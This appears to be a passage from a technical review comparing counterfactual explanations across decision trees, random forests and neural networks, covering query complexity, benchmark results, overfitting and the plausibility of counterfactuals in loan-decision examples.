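A free feature can take any value, which is a demanding test for a network. The boxes from Maragno and colleagues allow a small deviation in every feature at once, and on Diabetes they were much easier to compute for networks than for large forests. A box would be more useful to a person who can't meet a target exactly, while a free feature would suit someone for whom that one feature may change completely.

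### What else differs besides the model

The exact search by Ignatiev and colleagues took about seven times as long on the boosted trees as on the networks, but they used a MaxSAT solver for the trees and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi for the networks. The MaxSAT method that Khouna and colleagues tested was inefficient when leaves held numerical scores, as the leaves of boosted trees always do. The two MaxSAT methods are not the same, but another solver might well have narrowed or reversed the gap.

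The times for trees are also processor time, while those for networks are wall-clock time. This difference probably matters little, because Gurobi ran on a single thread, where the two measures are usually close. The tree times also exclude the time taken to set up the constraints, which Ignatiev and colleagues did once per dataset. In the comparison of CPCF and OCEAN, set-up accounted for much of the difference between methods.

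The point-based methods don't give a consistent ranking of the model types either. The Wachter search took about ten times as long on the trees as on the networks, Growing Spheres took five times as long on the networks as on the trees, and DiCE took about the same time on both.

Maragno and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because they describe every model in the same mixed-integer form. But they set the large constant that switches a leaf's rules on and off to 1,000 for trees and ensembles, and used 100 in the rules for networks. When features lie between 0 and 1, a constant slightly above 1 is enough for an ordinary test on one feature. Needlessly large constants weaken a solver's lower bounds, although modern solvers can tighten some of them automatically. Maragno and colleagues suggest that OCEAN's formulation would speed up the master problem for tree-based models,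 so their forest times are probably longer than necessary.

Size is harder to control, because trees and units have no common measure. A forest of 100 trees with depth 3 has up to 8^100 combinations of leaves, or about 10^90, while a network with 100 units has at most 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. Most of these never occur, but 100 trees and 100 units are clearly not equal in size. The networks in the study by Ignatiev and colleagues had only 24 hidden units and at most 1,121 weights, whereas the boosted models had 50 trees for each class, or 550 on the datasets with eleven classes. These models were mostly matched by accuracy, which is more relevant to a bank choosing between them. But a bank with more complicated data might need a much larger network, and the eight-layer networks on which MIP-EXP failed for most inputs had 512 hidden units.

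## Searching when only the model's predictions can be seen

The exact methods described so far all start from a complete description of the model. An outside adviser who has only the bank's web form can submit an invented application, read the decision and choose what to try next. Researchers call each submission a query.

Suppose the adviser is helping the applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £16,000. The bank would approve the same application with no debts, so there must be a threshold between £0 and £16,000. Halving the interval 14 times shows that it is £8,000. The bank would also approve an income of £100,000 with the debts unchanged, and halving that interval 17 times gives a threshold of £40,000. She has now used 33 queries.

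The two-test tree from the earlier loan example and the forest of three trees both give exactly these answers. But only the forest approves a smaller rise in income combined with a smaller cut in debts, so the adviser cannot tell the two models apart until she submits applications that change both features. A program with access to the tree would only need to check its two approving leaves.

Apart from the method's own calculations, the time such a search takes is

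number of queries × time per query

A model can be slow to search because the search needs many queries or because each query is slow. The number of queries depends on which applications the model approves, and the time per query depends on how the software computes a decision.

### How many queries a monotone model needs

*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies monotone models, in which raising a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. (The scale for debts is reversed, so a lower debt counts as a higher value.) It measures distance by the number of features that change. Let d be the total number of features and Δ the number of changes in the closest counterfactual.

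Their result also depends on the model's sensitivity, S. An application's sensitivity is the number of features that could each reverse the decision if changed alone, and S is the highest such number for any possible application. For the bank that approves anyone who owns a house or has both a steady job and a guarantor, S is 2. An applicant with only a job could get the loan by buying a house or finding a guarantor, and no application has more than two such features. S would still be 2 if the form had a thousand other questions that didn't affect the decision. If a bank instead approves anyone with at least 15 "yes" answers out of 30, S is 16, because an applicant with 14 could get the loan by changing any one of the 16 "no" answers.

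| Search | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Brute force | d^O(Δ) |
| Algorithm from Blanc and colleagues | S^O(Δ) · log d |
| Any algorithm, on the hardest monotone models | at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) |

Here O(Δ) means at most some constant times Δ, and Ω(Δ) means at least some constant times Δ. When each feature is either yes or no, the algorithm returns every closest counterfactual with high probability.

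Brute-force search tries changing each feature alone, then every pair, then every set of three. If there are 1,000 yes-or-no features and the closest counterfactual changes three of them, this can take 166,667,500 queries. At a millisecond per query, the search would take almost two days.

If S is 20 and all the hidden constants are 1, the new algorithm needs about 20³ × 10, or 80,000 queries, which would take 80 seconds. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constants are 1, and if the exponent were 2Δ instead of Δ, the algorithm would need 640 million queries, more than brute force. The theorem mainly describes how the number of queries grows. Doubling the number of features to 2,000 makes brute force take about eight times as many queries, while the algorithm's bound rises by only a tenth. With only 30 features, the algorithm offers little gain, because brute force needs just the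 4,525 queries worked out earlier for up to three changes.

For the lower bound, Blanc and colleagues construct a model that works like a combination lock. Suppose it approves anyone with at least four "yes" answers among 20 features, and also anyone whose "yes" answers are exactly one secret set of three. For an applicant who answers "no" to everything, the smallest change that wins approval is to switch the three answers in the secret set. There are 1,140 sets of three, and each query can test at most one, so a 50% chance of finding the secret one takes at least 569 queries. With 1,000 features instead of 20, it takes about 83 million.

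The log d term comes from a much simpler model, which approves anyone who answers "yes" to one particular question out of d. With 1,000 questions, the adviser needs at least nine queries for an even chance of finding the right one. Ten queries guarantee finding it, because the adviser can answer "yes" to half the questions, see whether the bank approves, and keep halving the group that contains the right one. A local search, in which every query changes one answer from an earlier query, needs at least 500 queries for an even chance. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, proves a similar limit on local search for the related problem of finding a small set of features that guarantees the current decision.

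This simplest of models is a decision tree with a single test. A program that can read the tree finds the counterfactual immediately.

These bounds depend on the sensitivity of the decisions, the number of features and the number of changes needed, not on whether the model is a tree, a forest or a network. If a tree and a network approve exactly the same applications, they return the same prediction for every query, so any search needs the same number of queries for both. The type of model affects the query count only because different types tend to learn different decisions from the same data.

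### Searching a tree without building it

The algorithm works because any monotone model can be rewritten as a decision tree whose depth is at most a fixed power of S. The whole tree may be far too large to write down, so the algorithm computes only the parts near the applicant's path.

1. It finds a certificate, a small set of features for which some combination of values settles the decision regardless of the others. This takes on the order of log d queries, multiplied by a power of S.
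2. It uses the features in the certificate as the next tests in the tree.
3. It repeats this for the remaining features on each branch that it follows. After at most 2S rounds the decision is settled.
4. To check whether a branch is settled, it submits one application with all the remaining features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. If the model gives both the same decision, it must give every application in between that decision too.

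The search follows paths that depart from the applicant's answers once, then those that depart twice, and so on. A full tree of depth 20 has more than a million paths, but only 1,351 depart from the applicant's answers three times or fewer.

When the features are numerical and an applicant has been refused, the algorithm tries only the highest value of each feature, because if any increase helps, the largest one does too. It therefore identifies which features she would have to change, such as her income and debts, but finding out by how much would take further queries. Blanc and colleagues leave other distance measures, such as L1, to future work.

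### What the assumption excludes

Many sensible rules are not monotone. A bank may refuse both very small and very large loans, and a medical model may treat both low and high blood pressure as dangerous. Trees, forests and networks trained on real data also tend to learn accidental reversals unless they are constrained to be monotone.

With such a model, checking the lowest and highest values is no longer enough to rule out a branch, because the model may refuse both applications and still approve one in between. At the extreme, it approves only one combination of 20 yes-or-no answers and refuses the other 1,048,575. Each refusal then rules out only the application submitted, and a search with no other information needs about 524,000 queries on average. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) describes a similar increase for certificates, where the number of queries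 must grow exponentially with the size of the certificate if the model isn't monotone.

A brute-force search over yes-or-no features does not need the assumption. Numerical features have too many possible values to try them all, so most methods sample instead.

### A genetic search on forests and networks

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, ran five sampling methods on random forests and neural networks, using only the models' predictions. Their five datasets have 10 to 20 features each. The two types of model were about equally accurate, except on data about garment workers' productivity, where the forest averaged 79% and the network 70%.

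The paper's own method, CoGS, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random candidates that copy some of their feature values from the applicant. In each of 100 generations, it swaps values between pairs of candidates and makes small random changes to others. It then compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the lower loss. The loss is half the average change per feature, plus half the share of features changed, plus 1 if the model does not assign the desired class. The first two terms add up to at most 1, so a valid counterfactual almost never has a higher loss than an invalid one.

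The other methods were DiCE (in its genetic version), Growing Spheres, LORE and Nelder–Mead. LORE creates artificial records near the applicant, labels them with the hidden model's predictions, trains a decision tree on them and reads a counterfactual rule off that tree. Nelder–Mead is a classic optimiser that moves a small cluster of points by repeatedly replacing the worst one. The table shows how often each method found a counterfactual, as a percentage, first for the forest and then for the network.

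| Method | Credit risk | Income | House prices | Productivity | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DiCE | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Growing Spheres | 46 / 87 | 89 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 51 | 30 / 49 |
| LORE | 56 / 52 | 20 / 28 | 68 / 68 | 24 / 76 | 60 / 84 |
| Nelder–Mead | 8 / 14 | 5 / 11 | 4 / 9 | 3 / 11 | 14 / 51 |

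The type of model made no difference to how often CoGS and DiCE succeeded. It made a large difference for Growing Spheres, but which model was easier depended on the dataset. Growing Spheres was designed for numerical features, so it treated categories as numbers and rounded them at the end. It succeeded every time on the house price data, which contain only one categorical feature, so its failures elsewhere probably have more to do with categorical features than with the type of model. LORE's percentages are rough because it was so slow that Virgolin and Fracaros ran it on only 25 inputs per model and dataset.

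Nelder–Mead did better on the network than on the forest for all five datasets. Virgolin and Fracaros suggest that the method searches well close to the applicant but fails when counterfactuals are further away. If so, more applicants may have had a nearby counterfactual in the network than in the forest. This is only an indirect hint, because the study reports each method's loss relative to that of CoGS on the same model, and those ratios can't show whether counterfactuals are closer in one model than in the other.

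Predictions generally took less time on the networks than on the forests, which had 50 or 500 trees. The tests ran on computers with slightly different processors, so the times are reliable only to an order of magnitude. With 1,000 candidates and 100 generations, one run of CoGS needs on the order of 100,000 predictions, and Virgolin and Fracaros ran it five times per input and kept the best result. Making that many predictions is practical inside a bank but not through a web form.

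### The price of a prediction

*NICE*, by Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, reports a larger comparison across 40 datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each dataset and 200 inputs per model. All ten methods could use the training data and the model's numerical score, whereas the adviser sees only a yes or a no.

NICE finds the nearest known record that the model correctly assigns to the other class. It then copies values from that record into the application one at a time until the decision changes. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the copy that improves the score most, for example per unit of distance. If the record and the application differ in 30 features, this takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 predictions. It always succeeds, because the last possible candidate is the known record itself.

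The table gives results for two versions of NICE and four other methods. CBR adapts past cases, and SEDC replaces values with the feature's average or most common value.

| Method | Coverage, network | Coverage, forest | Milliseconds, network | Milliseconds, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, known record unchanged | 100% | 100% | 3.7 | 61.8 |
| NICE, optimised for proximity | 100% | 100% | 20 | 926 |
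| CBR | 62.7% | 48.3% | 26 | 321 |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 72.0% | 46 | 1,500 |
| Prototype method | 76.7% | 68.2% | 19,316 | 799,340 |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 63.3% | 130,783 | 2,016,937 |

These searches took between 12 and 46 times as long on the forest as on the network. Brughmans and colleagues attribute the gap to prediction time, which is much longer for a forest. The simplest version of NICE supports this explanation. It does little more than look up a record, so it should need about as many predictions for either model, but it still took 17 times as long on the forest. The version optimised for proximity took 46 times as long, so it may also have needed more steps on the forest, although the times alone are not enough to confirm this.

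All four methods that sometimes failed had lower coverage on the forest, by 6 to 14 percentage points. This is the most consistent sign in these benchmarks that forests are somewhat harder to search from predictions alone. The prototype method's gap probably comes partly from estimating slopes on a model that has none, but CBR doesn't use slopes and had the largest gap. However, the two models were not always equally good. On the Hill_Valley dataset, the network ranked cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), while the forest did little better than chance (0.557).

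DiCE took more than half an hour per explanation on the forests but at most a fifth of a second in the benchmark by Chou and colleagues, so we can infer little from a method's name alone about how many queries it will make.

*NICE* tests whether counterfactuals found for a neural network also work on a random forest, and vice versa. When NICE optimised for proximity, 69% of the counterfactuals found for the network also changed the forest's decision, and 63% of those found for the forest also changed the network's. When it returned unaltered known records, the figures were 94% and 81%. Many of the close counterfactuals therefore depend on details of one model's boundary that the other model, trained on the same data, does not share. The paper's distance rankings cannot show which model has closer counterfactuals, because they compare the methods separately for each model.

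### Benchmarks that cannot separate the models

Guidotti also tested a random forest and a deep network, on four datasets with 100 inputs for each combination, but averaged the results over all of them because, he says, the deviations between datasets and models were minor. This is weak evidence that the type of model matters little, because the averages don't show how large the deviations were. The averages also don't all cover the same models, since the version of DiCE he used could explain only the networks.

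Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten methods on 22 datasets and concluded that performance depends heavily on the model, among other things. But all their models were neural networks with one hidden layer, because they chose only methods whose code could handle networks. Their study can therefore show differences between individual networks, but not between networks and trees.

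Most newer benchmarks, including the one by Furman and colleagues, have the same gap. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tests whether counterfactuals survive changes to the model, but it includes only neural networks because two of its methods require gradients, which trees don't provide.

In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, Growing Spheres was slower on neural networks than on boosted trees, the reverse of the pattern in *NICE*. The trees were at most three or four levels deep, which makes predictions fast, but Growing Spheres also changed more features in the networks, which suggests a longer search.

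### What remains of a single tree's advantage

When a tree's structure is hidden, it can no longer be used to prove that a counterfactual is the closest. Virgolin and Fracaros note that a model with no known regularity could resemble Swiss cheese, with holes anywhere. In that case, nothing about nearby points can be inferred from a prediction at one point. The adviser doesn't know that the bank uses a small tree, so she can't rule out a narrow region of approvals between two refusals. Even if she knew it was a tree, she would also need to know a limit on its size or on how narrow its boxes can be.

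A shallow tree still has advantages here because each of its decisions depends on only a few features. In a tree of depth 5, every application passes at most five tests. Changing a feature outside those tests leaves the application in the same leaf, so the sensitivity is at most 5. Reaching any other leaf also never requires changing more than five features. A forest of a hundred such trees has no such limit, because its trees can together test every feature on the form. A search that uses only predictions can benefit from the tree's limits without seeing the tree, and each prediction also takes little compute.

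The benchmark by Chou and colleagues is the only one of these comparisons to include a single tree. Its results favoured the tree with Growing Spheres, as one would expect from low sensitivity, but not consistently with DiCE.

An outsider can sometimes recover the whole advantage by reconstructing the tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares attacks that copy a hidden model by querying it. One of them, PathFinding (Tramèr et al., 2016), can reproduce a decision tree's predictions exactly if the server reports which leaf each application reaches. The adviser could then run the leaf-by-leaf search on her own copy. PathFinding does not work on random forests, and a web form that returns only yes or no does not reveal the leaf.

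## How overfitting and model size change the distance to the nearest counterfactual

Two models of the same type can differ as much as a tree and a network do. A bank can stop growing its decision tree after a few tests, or let it grow until it classifies every past customer correctly. The larger tree is more likely to overfit, meaning it learns accidents of its training data along with patterns that hold for new customers. The usual sign of overfitting is much higher accuracy on the training data than on new data.

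### A boundary that bends around one customer

Suppose the bank predicts repayment from income alone. Past customers with incomes above £40,000 repaid their loans. Those with incomes of £20,000, £22,000 and so on up to £38,000 defaulted, except for one customer on £26,000. A tree with one test approves incomes above £40,000 and wrongly rejects the customer on £26,000. A fully grown tree adds thresholds halfway between that customer's income and the neighbouring ones, so it also approves incomes between £25,000 and £27,000.

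For an applicant with an income of 30, the closest counterfactual is 10 away in the small tree and 3 away in the large one. The exceptional customer is 14 from the boundary in the small tree. In the large tree, that customer and the neighbours with incomes of 24 and 28 are each 1 away. A boundary that separates one record from its neighbours has to pass between them, so it is close to all of them.

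Overfitting can also increase the distance for some applicants. If a customer on £41,000 had defaulted and the next one up earned £43,000, the fully grown tree would move its main threshold from £40,000 to £42,000. An applicant on £39,000 would then need £3,000 more instead of £1,000.

Averaging many trees does not necessarily help. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the records. Every fully grown tree whose sample includes the customer on £26,000 predicts approval at that income, so most trees in the forest do.

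### The chance that a random change reverses the decision

Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, turn this intuition into a formula. They call the L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary its margin, γ. This is also the distance to the closest counterfactual, so a change shorter than γ never reverses the decision. For a chosen radius ε, they define the ε-valid counterfactual probability, p, as the chance that a random change with a length between γ and ε reverses the decision.

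Their main theorem assumes a flat boundary and random changes spread evenly over the permitted region. With n features,

p = ½ · εⁿ / (εⁿ − γⁿ) · I(1 − (γ/ε)²; (n + 1)/2, ½)

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function. Half its value is the share of a ball of radius ε that lies beyond a flat cut at distance γ from the centre. The fraction in the middle corrects for the definition's exclusion of changes shorter than γ. An input almost on the boundary has a p of about one half, because half of all directions lead across. With nine features and a radius of 1.5, p is 27% at a margin of 0.3, 5% at 0.75, and 0.1% at 1.2.

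For curved boundaries, another theorem treats the boundary as flat near the closest counterfactual, which is accurate only when ε is barely larger than γ. This approximation is least reliable for overfitted models, the ones of most interest here, because their boundaries bend sharply. The theorems also don't prove that overfitting reduces the margin. Veglianti and colleagues rely on earlier work for that, including a 2019 proof by Wu and Yu that the average margin shrinks as training progresses.

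The probability p is the chance that a random change hits a counterfactual, not the chance that one exists. If the margin is 1.2 and the radius is 1.5, a counterfactual certainly exists within the radius and an exact search will find it, but a random change will hit one only about once in a thousand tries. So p is useful for judging how easy the search is for a method that samples at random, such as Growing Spheres, and much less useful for a method that follows gradients or reads the model.

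The experiments used the Water Potability dataset, which has nine measurements of whether water is safe to drink, and the Air Quality dataset, which has 14 features. Veglianti and colleagues estimated p from 1,000 random changes to each training record. On the water data, they trained a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers for 6,000 epochs, or passes through the data. As training accuracy rose, the average margin fell and the average p rose.

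They also trained two five-layer networks on each dataset, one with dropout, which switches off units at random during training to limit overfitting. In both networks p rose with training accuracy, but it stayed lower with dropout. The two networks for each dataset were the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

Training accuracy is a poor measure of overfitting because it also rises when a model learns a real pattern. For example, a model that refuses every applicant has no counterfactuals, and the first sensible rule it learns creates some. The margins also come from training records, which an overfitted boundary bends around. A bank mostly has to explain decisions about new applicants, for whom the effect may be weaker.

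### A training penalty for close counterfactuals

*Generalizability through Explainability* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same four researchers, provides better evidence on timing. They trained a network on the water data without protection against overfitting and tracked its error on held-out data. When that error began to rise, the average distance to the counterfactuals began to fall. This links the shorter distance to overfitting and not just to learning, although the result comes from one network on one dataset.

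They use the link to design a training penalty called CF-Reg. The program minimises

L − α · D

where L is the ordinary training error, D is the average distance between training records and their counterfactuals, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting D rewards the model for keeping its boundary away from the records.

A full search for every record would make training very slow. For a linear model, however, the penalised search from Wachter and colleagues has an exact solution, and the length of the change is

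|t| · ‖θ‖ / (β + ‖θ‖²)

Here t is the gap between the current score and the target score, ‖θ‖ is the steepness of the model, and β is the search's weight on distance. The program treats a network as linear, using its slope at the record.

The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The middle column gives the best result from the standard remedies, which are dropout and two penalties on large weights.

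| Model and dataset | No remedy | Best standard remedy | CF-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Water | 66.0 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Two-layer network, Water | 67.6 | 67.9 | 68.0 |
| Logistic regression, Phoneme (speech sounds) | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Two-layer network, Phoneme | 86.8 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 (photographs, two classes) | 66.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |

Only the 1.6-point gain for logistic regression on the water data is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the photographs, CF-Reg beat the best standard remedy by 0.8 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. It also increased the training time on them from 370 to 1,288 seconds.

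These accuracies don't measure how far the counterfactuals moved, and D doesn't measure this distance reliably. Suppose t is 1 and β is 2, about the value that Giorgi and colleagues used for their networks. If the steepness is 10, the formula gives 0.098, close to the true distance of 0.1. If the steepness is 0.1, the true distance is 10, but the formula gives 0.05 because the penalised search stops long before it reaches the target. A low D can therefore mean that the boundary is very close or very far away.

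The two papers tested only logistic regressions and neural networks, not decision trees or random forests, so the claim that overfitting also brings counterfactuals closer in trees rests on the geometric argument.

### How far counterfactuals move when the data get noisier

Christodoulou and Sun (2026), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, included random forests but no single decision trees. They added noise to the features and flipped some of the labels, retrained the models, and searched again for counterfactuals for the same people. They generated about 100,000 counterfactuals across synthetic data and three real datasets: German Credit, Adult and Give Me Some Credit.

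They tested eleven combinations of model and search method. They paired ordinary logistic regression with a mixed-integer program, DiCE, NICE and a method based on reinforcement learning. They paired random forests with DiCE, NICE and the reinforcement learning method, and neural networks with DiCE and NICE. They also paired two versions of a Bayesian logistic regression with the mixed-integer program.

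Their measure is the L1 distance between the new counterfactual and the one from the least noisy data, divided by the total size of the values in the least-noisy one. This differs from the distance between a counterfactual and the applicant. If a bank first tells someone to earn £10,000 more and, after retraining its model, tells them to owe £10,000 less, the advice has changed completely but the counterfactual is no closer to the applicant.

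The table shows the median shift on a synthetic dataset with two features, at low, medium and high noise.

| Model | NICE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.00 / 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 1.05 |
| Random forest | 0.00 / 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.91 / 1.25 |
| Neural network | 0.20 / 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 1.03 / 1.06 |

The counterfactual method mattered more than the type of model. DiCE's counterfactuals moved a long way even at low noise, probably because it ran as a random search, which gives varied answers anyway. With NICE at high noise, the counterfactuals for the forest and the network moved about twice as far as those for logistic regression. This is consistent with the overfitting explanation, since logistic regression has a straight boundary that cannot bend around a mislabelled record.

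Small losses of accuracy sometimes came with large shifts. For the forest on Adult, accuracy fell from 83% to 80% while the median shift with NICE rose from 36 to 46 on the paper's scale, an increase of 28% (the paper gives 22%, which is the rise as a share of the larger number). On synthetic datasets, a 25% loss of accuracy doubled the shift with 10 features and tripled it with 40.

Christodoulou and Sun used DiCE on logistic regression to find counterfactuals for a 28-year-old in the Adult data who had no capital gains. At four successive noise levels, the counterfactuals had capital gains of $40,640, $61,569, $82,140 and $81,960, and ages of 25, 25, 61 and 19. The model's accuracy fell by less than 10% over the same range.

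No combination was the most stable in every test. On the synthetic data with 40 features, the networks' counterfactuals were the most stable. They again hardly moved when Christodoulou and Sun left out some input variables to imitate a bank with incomplete information. On Give Me Some Credit at the highest noise levels, the forest was more accurate than the network but its counterfactuals moved further, so the more accurate model does not always give the more dependable explanations.

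### Training that pushes the boundary away

Some training methods deliberately keep the boundary at a distance from the data. Adversarial training, a defence against the adversarial examples described earlier, minimises the average over all training records of

max loss(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The program looks for the change of size at most r that most increases the error on a record, then adjusts the weights so that the altered record still gets the right class. If training succeeds completely, no training record has a counterfactual within r.

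Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, trained logistic regressions and neural networks this way on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with r between 0 and 0.3. Counterfactuals were always further away for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones, and the gap grew with r. When r exceeded 0.2, the average share of searches that reached the desired class fell to zero.

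Counterfactuals may still have existed despite that collapse, because the searches had a limited budget and may have stopped too early. The models may also have become nearly useless. If two customers of opposite classes are less than 0.6 apart, the model has to misclassify one of them or place its boundary less than 0.3 from at least one.

Krishna and colleagues also prove limits on how much counterfactual distances can differ between an ordinary and a robust model. These limits apply whichever model has the larger distances, so the evidence that robust models have more distant counterfactuals comes from the experiments.

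Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of model size directly on Adult, with r at 0.3, by increasing the number of hidden layers and the units in each layer. The gap in distance between robust and ordinary networks stayed about the same. This suggests that robust training has a similar effect on distance at every size they tried, but a constant gap does not show whether larger networks have closer counterfactuals.

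A more flexible form of robust training avoids most of the extra distance. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) point out in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* that a fixed radius treats all customers alike, including those who narrowly miss approval. Adaptive methods vary the radius between records. They trained seven small networks on each of three datasets: one in the ordinary way, four with fixed radii from 0.05 to 0.2, and two with adaptive methods. They then searched for counterfactuals for 1,000 refused people per network.

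Training with a fixed radius made the counterfactuals more distant. Max-margin training, an adaptive method, left the distances almost the same as for the ordinary network, although it made the network more resistant to attacks. Hardy and colleagues find this unintuitive. The gain in robustness was smaller than with a fixed radius, at least for attacks within that radius.

On Adult and HELOC, networks trained with larger fixed radii had more distant counterfactuals but predicted less accurately, so a longer distance does not always indicate better generalisation. Veglianti and colleagues propose their probability p as a measure of overfitting, but a low p can also come from training with too large a radius.

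### Why a shorter distance is not a better explanation

In the fully grown tree, the applicant on £30,000 can get the loan by earning £3,000 less. This closest counterfactual correctly describes the model, but following it would be foolish. The small tree's counterfactual, earning £10,000 more, is further away but far more sensible.

More distant counterfactuals are not necessarily better either. In Hardy and colleagues' experiments, adaptive training gave counterfactuals that were closer to the applicant than those from fixed-radius training, and also closer to real people in the desired class. Altmeyer and colleagues report that training networks on their own counterfactuals made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible. When they protected features that a person can't change, the distance to a valid counterfactual fell by 19% on average. Protecting age, for example, tilts the boundary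 so that the decision depends less on age, and smaller changes to the other features are then enough to alter it.

Average distances also depend on how the researcher scales the features. Suppose one model would approve an applicant if she earned £10,000 more, and another would approve her if she owed £6,000 less. In pounds, the second model has the closer counterfactual. But if incomes typically vary by £20,000 and debts by £4,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives distances of 0.5 and 1.5, so the first model has the closer one.

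Adding features also changes the scale of the distances. To make their logistic regression overfit, Veglianti and colleagues expanded the nine water measurements into 5,005 features by adding powers and products, and raised the radius from 1.5 to 35 to compensate. A random change in that space can alter a sample's acidity without altering the square of its acidity, which is impossible in a real sample. The distances for this model therefore can't be compared with those for the network, which used the original nine features.

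### Separating overfitting from the type of model

Differences in overfitting between a tree and a network can look like an effect of the model type. Chou and colleagues tried to match their models' accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy on new data can overfit to different degrees. A fully grown tree may classify every training record correctly while a network whose training was stopped early gets many of them wrong, even if both are equally accurate on new data. The short distances that Growing Spheres found for the benchmark's trees could therefore come partly from thresholds around individual training records.

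A fair test would be to train each type of model at several sizes, from too simple to badly overfitted, and record the gap between training and test accuracy for each model. The next step would be to measure the distance to the closest counterfactual for the same new applicants, with the same feature scaling. If trees and networks with equal accuracy gaps had counterfactuals at similar distances, overfitting would explain most of the apparent difference between types, but if the distances still differed, the type of model itself would matter.

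None of these studies includes that test, so we still don't know whether complexity within a model type matters more than the type itself. The test would need an exact search, which is already fast enough for single trees, forests of a hundred shallow trees and networks with two small hidden layers.

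## Whether the type of model makes counterfactuals more plausible or easier to understand

A decision tree is easier to read than a neural network, but its counterfactuals are not necessarily easier to read, because a refused applicant usually sees only the counterfactual. She can follow "Cut your debts from £16,000 to £8,000" without knowing whether the bank uses a tree, a forest or a network. The type of model makes the advice harder to follow only if it leads the search to worse advice, such as a longer list of changes. Growing Spheres returned longer lists for networks than for trees, but the exact search by Ignatiev and colleagues returned about equally short lists for both.

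### What a person gains by reading the tree

A readable tree also lets someone compare the path of the original application with the path of the counterfactual. In the two-test loan tree, both paths take the "no" branch at the first test (income above £40,000) and separate at the second (debts of at most £8,000). The applicant can see that the bank would approve her with any debts up to £8,000, whatever she earned. A forest of a hundred trees has a hundred such pairs of paths, plus a vote to count. In a network, the comparison gives only a list of units that switch on or off.

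In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) chose a decision tree for their user studies because, they argued, a less transparent model would have given them less control over which counterfactuals participants saw. Their program compares the path of a refused loan application with the paths that lead to approval and turns the differences into up to 15 counterfactuals. It discards any that lower the applicant's income or credit score.

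The range of acceptable values may be the most useful thing a tree adds. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw scores for each feature's importance, single counterfactuals or counterfactuals with a range for each feature. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The group with single counterfactuals also did better, but not significantly (p = 0.079), and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. When participants later guessed the model's predictions without help, no group did significantly better than the others.

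A decision tree's leaf gives these ranges without extra computation. For a random forest or a neural network, a program has to compute them, as Maragno and colleagues do with their boxes, and this can take minutes or fail. Once the ranges are known, the explanation reads the same for every type of model.

### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

The type of model can affect plausibility more directly, because some models predict approval for combinations of values unrelated to any past customer. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it, without crossing the decision boundary, to a training record that the model correctly assigns to the same class. They argue that a physician should not rely on an explanation that no existing medical case supports.

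Suppose a bank uses a forest of three trees:

- The first approves incomes above £40,000 and also incomes between £25,000 and £27,000, because one customer on £26,000 with small debts repaid a loan.
- The second approves only debts between £19,000 and £21,000, because several high earners with debts of that size repaid theirs.
- The third approves only incomes above £40,000.

The forest approves everyone who earns more than £40,000, because the first and third trees agree on them. It also approves people who earn about £26,000 and owe about £20,000, because the first and second trees happen to agree there. For the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £16,000, this isolated pocket is a total change of £6,000 away, while the main region is £10,000 away. The closest counterfactual is therefore to earn £3,000 less and owe £3,000 more. It is valid because the forest would approve the applicant,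 but unjustified because the bank has never had a customer in that pocket.

A single tree cannot create such a pocket. Each leaf's decision comes from the training records inside it, so an approving leaf contains at least one customer who repaid. A straight line from any point in the leaf to that customer stays inside the leaf's box. Laugel (2020) notes in *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers* that decision trees and logistic regression have no unjustified counterfactuals by construction.

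For other models, Laugel and colleagues test the neighbourhood of each input as follows:

1. The program finds the nearest training record that the model correctly assigns to the other class. The distance to this record sets the radius of a ball around the input.
2. It draws many random points in the ball and keeps those that the model assigns to the other class.
3. It links any two of these points that are less than a small distance ε apart. Every point that a chain of links connects to the training record is justified.
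4. For the remaining groups of points, it searches further out, shell by shell, for a chain to some other correctly classified record. Groups that never connect to one are unjustified.

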